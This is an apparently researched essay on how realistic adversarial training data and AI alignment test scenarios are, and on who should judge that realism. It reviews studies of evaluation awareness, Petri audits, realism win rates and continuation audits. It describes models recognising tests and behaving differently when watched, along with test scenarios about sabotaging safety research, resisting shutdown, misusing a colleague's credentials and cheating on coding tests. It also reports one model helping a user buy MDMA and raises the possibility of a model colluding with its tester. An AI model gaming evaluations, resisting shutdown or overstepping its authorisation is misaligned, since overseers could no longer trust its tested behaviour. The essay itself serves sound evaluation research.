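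The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The expert test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and the adversarial data gave no advantage on outside test sets either. The longer study also collected about 700 claims per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues collected about three questions per passage and may have stopped at the stage where ordinary data does best. Retraining the model between rounds explains only part of the difference, because after 20 rounds, data collected against a model that was never retrained was still better for training than data collected without a model.

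Raters would presumably have accepted nearly all of this text as human writing, yet BERT's scores on outside tests differed by almost ten points between the best and worst question sets. Text written by people is therefore not always useful training data. These results don't show whether stranger text would have done worse, because no group trained on it. Wallace and colleagues let raters flag ungrammatical claims and spam, but they removed flagged claims from every group.

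Fluency is also a poor substitute for a realism judgement because people trying to fool a model write fluent questions that nobody would otherwise ask. One worker in the question-answering study asked what number is one less than the largest number in the passage. A rater checking for tampering would accept this question, but a rater judging whether a real user might ask it probably wouldn't.

### Rules in place of ratings

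Realism can also mean obeying the rules of a domain. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on examples from attacks that ignore such rules, which take little compute, can protect a model against attacks that follow them. They compared the two kinds using the same number of training examples. The rule-breaking examples worked well for detecting malicious network traffic but brought little or no benefit for text and malware, and adding more of them did not solve the problem.

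Using unrealistic examples would have saved a lot of time, since a realistic malware example took about 45 seconds to make and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds. The researchers explained the results by how the attacks move an input in the model's feature space. Unrealistic examples helped when they moved it in the same direction as the realistic attack and about as far. By this explanation, an example's similarity to the expected attack in feature space matters more than its appearance.

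The text result is only weak evidence about human judgement. TextFooler counts as realistic in this study because it swaps words for synonyms, but people often notice such swaps. Training on the same kind of attack that appears in the test also helps, however realistic the attack is.

### Newer experiments on language models

Adversarial training of chat models usually teaches them to refuse harmful requests. One fast method changes the numbers that represent a prompt's words, which produces inputs that no user could type. *MixAT* (2025) combines these inputs with attacks in actual text, and reports that the resulting models are more robust than those trained with earlier methods. This is only a step towards realism, because text that someone could type may still look unnatural.

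Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, because the training data covers too little of natural language. Their method starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model to generate prompts that would plausibly lead to it. They generated 1,000 prompts per harmful behaviour, kept the 16 whose answers a model judge rated most harmful, and applied the fast method to those. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods achieve with the same number of training updates.

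They also prove a bound that connects realism to robustness:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

R_real is the model's average worst-case loss on real prompts, R_gen is the same average on generated prompts, and M is the largest size the loss can have. ε is an upper bound on the average distance between the generator's distribution of prompts for a given answer and the real one. If ε is small, a model that does well on generated prompts must also do well on real ones.

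But ε describes the whole distribution, so a generator that repeated one natural prompt would pass every individual realism check and still have a large ε. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't directly cover the set used for training. The experimental result is also ambiguous, because the new prompts may have helped by being varied as well as natural.

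*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also suggests that variety matters. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for example to detect high-stakes conversations. Over ten rounds, attacker models wrote conversations that the probe would misclassify, and the researchers retrained the probe on those conversations. Retraining improved some probes, but none outperformed the best probe trained on conversations generated with an ordinary prompt.

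Developers already use automated attacks in training at scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI added generated prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, and that the model became more robust to them as training went on. This shows that the attacks are useful, but testing whether realism contributed would require separate training runs with realistic and unrealistic injections.

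### An experiment that would settle the question

Suppose a developer runs one search against one target model and collects 25,000 adversarial examples, after people have discarded those with wrong labels. Three raters then judge each example. If 30% are realistic, and each rater independently accepts 80% of those and 40% of the rest, the developer can form these training sets of about 5,000:

| Training set | How the developer chooses it | Share realistic |
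|---|---|---|
| Accepted | All three raters call it real | 77% |
| Scored | It has one of the highest automated scores | Depends on the score |
| Random | By lot from the whole pool | 30% |
| Rejected | By lot from those that at least two raters call fake | 6% |
| Ordinary | New inputs with no attack | Not applicable |

Comparing the accepted set with the rejected set requires no extra ratings, because the raters have already judged both, and it makes an effect easier to detect. If a fully realistic set would give five points more accuracy than a fully unrealistic one, and the benefit grows in proportion to the realistic share, the accepted set would beat the random set by 2.4 points and the rejected set by 3.5.

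Even a 3.5-point difference is hard to detect. With 1,000 test attacks per model and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 4.4 points; with 5,000 attacks, it is about 2 points. Each training set also needs several runs, because results can vary a lot between them. Kaushik and colleagues did ten runs for each set, and some of BERT's scores had standard deviations above five points.

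The sets should also match in the types of change they contain and in how badly the examples fool the target model. If people mostly accept small changes, the accepted set will contain weaker attacks, and a poor result might have nothing to do with realism. The developer could group the candidates by these two properties and draw equally from each group, but this would require a larger pool.

The experiment should compare realistic and randomly chosen examples both at equal numbers and at equal spending, because realistic examples might improve robustness more per example but less per dollar. At the prices in the *SCOOTER* study, the human ratings would cost about $4,400, while rating each example once with GPT-4o would cost about $42 in total. If the search makes examples for two cents each, choosing at random instead of using human ratings would save enough to make about 220,000 more.

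One round is enough to compare the sets on a shared pool. But in the study by Wallace and colleagues, adversarial data took more than four rounds to overtake ordinary data, so the developer should continue for several rounds, running the same search against each new model.

The final tests should use kinds of attack absent from the pool, including some that raters accept as real and some that they reject. People who don't know how each model was trained should also devise new attacks on it, as contractors did in the Redwood project. Ordinary inputs should come from both the original source and a different one. The scores should be reported separately, because training on the accepted set might give the best protection against realistic attacks and the worst against strange ones, and an average would hide that.

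## Who should judge the realism of test scenarios for language models and agents

Developers now build scenarios to test whether a language model will misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to sabotage research or avoid a shutdown. These scenarios are also adversarial examples, since developers design them to draw out an unwanted action. The observer that might detect something suspicious is the target model itself, whereas with a photograph or a film review it is a person, such as a guard or a moderator.

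Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use, which would make the results misleading. Training on recognisable scenarios could be worse, because the model might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

Many of these tests run on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer writes a short instruction about the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor then invents a setting, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the target model uses a tool, such as the contents of a file it opens. This exchange is called an audit. People, a separate model or another copy of the target model could judge whether it looks real.

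### What a rating of 4.10 out of 5 shows

Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) presents a benchmark of 904 machine-written scenarios that put models under pressure to lie, manipulate users or resist correction. Human reviewers first screened the scenarios, partly for realism. Then 100 "specialised AI participants" from Prolific rated the realism of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters for each.

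| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clarity of what the user wants | 4.35 |
| Importance of handling the situation well | 4.23 |
| Fit with the behaviour under test | 4.17 |
| Naturalness of the exchange | 3.91 |
| Plausibility in real use | 3.86 |
| "Overall realism" (average of all five) | 4.10 |

Only naturalness and plausibility measure realism, because a scenario can be clear, important and well suited to its purpose and still look staged. These two scores average about 3.9. Petrova and Burden attributed the lower plausibility score to scenarios designed to imitate attacks, which are rare in ordinary use.

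A score of 3.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate real conversations, which the study does not report. In the *SCOOTER* experiments, genuine photographs averaged the equivalent of 3.6 to 4.0 on a 1-to-5 scale. If real conversations also scored 3.9, these scenarios would be as convincing as real ones, but if they scored 4.7, raters would have noticed a clear difference. The score does show that people didn't find the scenarios absurd.

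The ratings are also a weak basis for choosing individual scenarios. The standard deviation for naturalness was 0.44, which is probably the spread between the scenarios' averages. If individual ratings of the same scenario have a standard deviation of about one point, averages of five ratings would have one of about 0.45 even among equally natural scenarios.

### Comparing a test with a real conversation

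Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used real transcripts as the standard. They showed a model judge an audit beside a transcript of real use and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of such pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. With N real transcripts and both orders of presentation, it is

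$$W=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_j+b_j)$$

where a_j is 1 if the audit beats real transcript j when shown first, b_j is 1 if it wins when shown second, and both are otherwise 0. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge picks the audit as often as the real transcript.

Ordinary Petri audits of coding tasks had a win rate of 4.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The rate rose to 32.8% when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases to copy from.

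When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to score single transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently classed real coding sessions as tests. Asking the judge to compare two transcripts avoids this problem, but the result depends on which real transcripts it sees. When both transcripts were real, Sonnet 4.5 judged conversations with harmful requests less realistic than coding sessions. A scenario about harm may therefore be judged less realistic than an ordinary coding session even if nothing else about it looks artificial. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

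The order of the two transcripts also matters. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon compared ten audits with ten real conversations and found that judges were more likely to accept an audit when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

Using both orders makes the comparison fair to each transcript, but it doesn't remove the effect on the win rate. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give every audit a rate of 50%, which looks like perfect realism. More generally, suppose that position alone decides a share s of the comparisons and that the audit wins a share w of the rest. The win rate is then

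$$W=\frac{s}{2}+(1-s)\,w$$

and s is also the gap between the two orders. With s at 40% and w at 5%, the win rate would be 23%, although the judge spots nearly every audit when it responds to the content.

Menon also found that when the same judges saw transcripts one at a time, they gave every audit a lower average score than every real conversation, which predicts a win rate of 0% for the audits. In pairs, however, Opus 4.5 preferred the audit 4.4% to 7% of the time, averaged over both orders, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 28% to 45% of the time. Position can't explain all of this for Sonnet 4.5, because even the lowest rate and the largest gap leave w at 11%. The model seems to judge a transcript differently when it can compare it with another. A model in use sees only its own conversation, so it may still recognise a test that did well in pairs.

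### Letting the target model criticise the test

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had copies of the target model both improve the audits and judge the results. They call their main method critique refinement. In the version they used most, each turn of the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts four possible next actions, such as a user message or the result of a tool call.
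2. For each draft, a copy of the target model explains what makes it look like a test and how to fix it. The auditor then revises the draft.
3. Another copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. Each draft goes through two rounds of criticism and comparison.
4. The four surviving drafts compete in pairs, and the audit continues with the winner.

Their other method, DISH, runs the target model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. The auditor still controls what happens in the conversation.

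The researchers compared each audit with 20 real coding sessions and 20 real chatbot conversations. Half of the conversations contained harmful requests, and the other half involved users in vulnerable or unusual situations. The table shows the realism win rates. DISH has its own baseline because the researchers tested it only on coding scenarios.

| Target model, also the judge | Ordinary audits | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audits | Coding audits with DISH |
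|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with all four models, but the judges still recognised most audits. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the best results on the coding scenarios, though the rate for GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

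Written criticism raised the win rate much more than choosing among drafts did. On Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism and revision raised it from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight drafts barely changed it. In the image search by Salamati and colleagues, the person's picks shaped the next batch of candidates, but picking among independent drafts gives the auditor no such guidance.

Because the judge was a copy of the critic, the audits might have seemed realistic only to that model. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Both methods still beat the ordinary audits, although the size of the gains changed. The absolute rates are much less informative than these comparisons. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, judged ordinary audits more realistic than real transcripts 66% of the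 time, probably because it is a weak judge rather than because the audits were excellent.

Win rates can rank the same two methods differently depending on what they are compared against. In one set of coding tasks, DISH audits beat real sessions slightly less often than ordinary audits did (13.6% against 15.8%), but won 59.2% of direct comparisons with ordinary audits. The researchers also found circular preferences in 13 of 250 cases, and a Bradley-Terry score can't represent such preferences.

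### Keeping the test while removing its signs

An audit can become more realistic because it no longer tests anything. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had two models rate how faithfully each audit followed its instruction, a check that plays much the same role as label validity does for images. With critique refinement, the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was smaller for the other models, and the realism gains remained among audits that stayed close to their instructions.

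GPT-5.5's criticism seems to have caused the larger drop. Only about 9% of its critiques took the test's specific aim into account, compared with 49% of those from Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic in a small experiment, the audits followed their instructions more closely again. A critic that judges only realism tends to remove the awkward situation that made the audit useful.

More realistic audits also produced different behaviour. In one ordinary audit, the system prompt openly described an illegal drug marketplace, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times to help a user buy MDMA. In the refined version, the prompt read like normal shop software and the user wrote like a customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then stopped helping one turn later. Evaluation awareness could explain the difference, but the refined request was also less blunt,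 and a model might comply with it even if it knew the situation was artificial.

Across all the scenarios, ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the earlier experiment by Kissane and colleagues, making the audits more realistic had no significant effect on how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tests. It is still unclear how much realism by itself changes what models do.

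### Is the task unusual, or is the setting fake?

A model may recognise a test because the task is strange or because the environment looks fake, and a better simulator can fix only the second problem. For example, a request to modify a shutdown script looks suspicious even on a real computer, while an ordinary debugging task looks suspicious if every file the model opens is implausibly neat.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the realism of the task from that of the environment. They collected real Claude Code sessions from their own institute, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and had a model summarise each task. They then recreated the tasks in an improved version of Petri, with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code. Because the tasks were ordinary, any difference that models noticed had to come largely from the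 environment.

When models compared a real session with a recreated one, the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, identified the recreation 62% of the time. Most did worse than the 50% expected by chance. An accuracy well below 50% would mean that a model detects a difference between the sessions but tends to mistake the real one for the recreation.

The result changed when Souly and colleagues used scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models they compared judged these scenarios more test-like than real sessions, despite the better environment. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

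Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario about resisting shutdown. Adding real prompts and codebases left the scenario's win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues pointed out that when a strange task makes a model suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still representative if the same task would make it suspicious in real use. This argument works only if such tasks come up in real use about as often as in the test and in about the same form, which is hard to establish for rare, high-stakes situations.

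Newer models may have reopened the gap in environments. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 spotted the simulation more than 80% of the time when either critique refinement or DISH was used alone. The two studies used different simulators and real sessions, which may also explain part of the change.

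### Continuing a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took most of the setting from existing coding sessions. They cut each of 100 public sessions partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges with a new target model. The audits tested for overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. In one scenario, the target model's own login fails, but a colleague's working credentials are in a nearby file.

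With three scenarios and three target models, this gave 900 audits. The researchers measured realism on 90 of them, drawn from ten of the original sessions, by comparing each with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those 30 contained real misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone would not identify a session as an audit.

| Transcript | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| The original sessions | 0.43 |
| Continuations of those sessions | 0.42 |
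| Audits invented from scratch | 0.29 |

The 0.43 for the original sessions is a baseline that the human ratings lacked. In a paired comparison, the continuations were 0.012 lower than the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.040 lower to 0.015 higher. Any real loss of realism is therefore likely to be small by this judge's standard, although ten sessions are a small sample.

However, the judge read the whole transcript, including the real opening that the continuation shared with the original. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. Lim and Neo concluded that a continuation's realism comes from the real opening, but a judge that paid little attention to the ending would produce the same pattern. A stricter test would show the opening once and ask which of two endings was real, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did when choosing between drafts.

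The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also wrote the continuations. It was not one of the three target models, so its verdict doesn't establish what they noticed. The targets' own comments offer some reassurance, because a scan found a possible sign of suspicion in only five of the 900 audits and no outright claim of being in a test. The same scan flagged one of 100 untouched sessions.

Realism had a drawback here too. Lim and Neo found that the auditor sometimes gave the target model no opportunity to misbehave. In several credentials audits, the target model never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. A low rate of misuse in those audits is partly a result of the model not having seen the login.

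### Where people and models could disagree

In an audit, an agent might open a server log and find exactly the three lines it needs. A person who has never read such a log may accept this, while the model may judge it too tidy. Souly and colleagues noticed that the auditor in ordinary Petri can define "suspiciously convenient" tools, which a rater without coding experience could easily miss.

A person may also reject a scenario for a flaw that doesn't seem to make the model suspect a test. In Petri audits, an AI plays the user, and people might find its messages stilted. Yet Ahlqvist and colleagues never saw a target model give a simulated user as its reason for suspecting a test. This is only weak evidence, because the models might have noticed without mentioning it.

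The experiments described here don't show how often such disagreements occur. Petrova and Burden collected realism ratings from people, while the win rates came from models. Lim and Neo had a person check verdicts on overeager behaviour in 30 audits, but not realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated their realism win rate against human judgement.

The closest they came was a check on evaluation awareness, in which one of the researchers read 65 transcripts and rated how clearly the target model had expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The average of two model judges' ratings correlated with the researcher's at 0.80. The researcher's ratings also supported the main result, with less suspicion under critique refinement in 31 matched pairs, more in four and no difference in 17. But the researcher was rating the suspicion the model expressed, not how real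 the scenario looked.

A direct comparison would give people, a separate model and the target model the same mixture of audits and real sessions, matched by task. Each would judge the transcripts one at a time and in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Audits that people judge to be real but the target model judges to be tests would show what a human filter misses. The number of real sessions each judge rejects would show how often it mistakes real use for a test.

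The choice of judge should depend on the purpose. If the worry is that the target model will recognise the test, its own judgement is the most relevant, because a scenario that convinces a person or a weaker model may still not convince the target. But relying on that judgement gives the model some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues warned that a model could use this influence to collude with its tester, although they saw no sign of it. A separate model is a useful check if it is at least as good as the target at spotting tests. People are better placed to judge whether a situation could arise in use and whether the audit still tests what it should.

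### Realism filters in testing and in training

Developers already build automated realism judgements into their audits. Petri 2.0, the 2026 version, has a realism filter in which a model scores each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that score too low for revision. Anthropic tuned the realism measures by hand to reduce how often models said they were in a test. It expected the measures to reduce unspoken awareness of testing too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Anthropic added DISH to the third version as an optional extra.

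A filter of this kind may do little against a strong model. In the coding tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, neither the Petri filter nor the real materials of Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate above 1% when GPT-5.5 was the judge. As in other searches, selection can also exploit a fixed filter. When Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most realistic of several audits of Sonnet 4.6, the selected audit's win rate was 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose it but 17.6% on held-out comparisons.

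Developers with access to real user traffic can invent less of their test scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that OpenAI has tested models by having them continue real user conversations with identifying details removed, and that the models showed about as much evaluation awareness as in normal use.

The experiments above used realism judgements only in testing, either to change the scenario that a model faced or to help researchers interpret the result. None of them trained a model on the scenarios or the ratings, so they can't show whether realistic scenarios make better training data.

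A model trained on the same scenarios may learn to recognise their style, so developers would need scenarios from a different source to test the result. If the target model also supplies the realism ratings, training changes how it judges realism as well as how it behaves. A higher win rate after training could then mean either that the scenarios had improved or that the model had become worse at recognising them. Only a judge left out of the training could help tell which.
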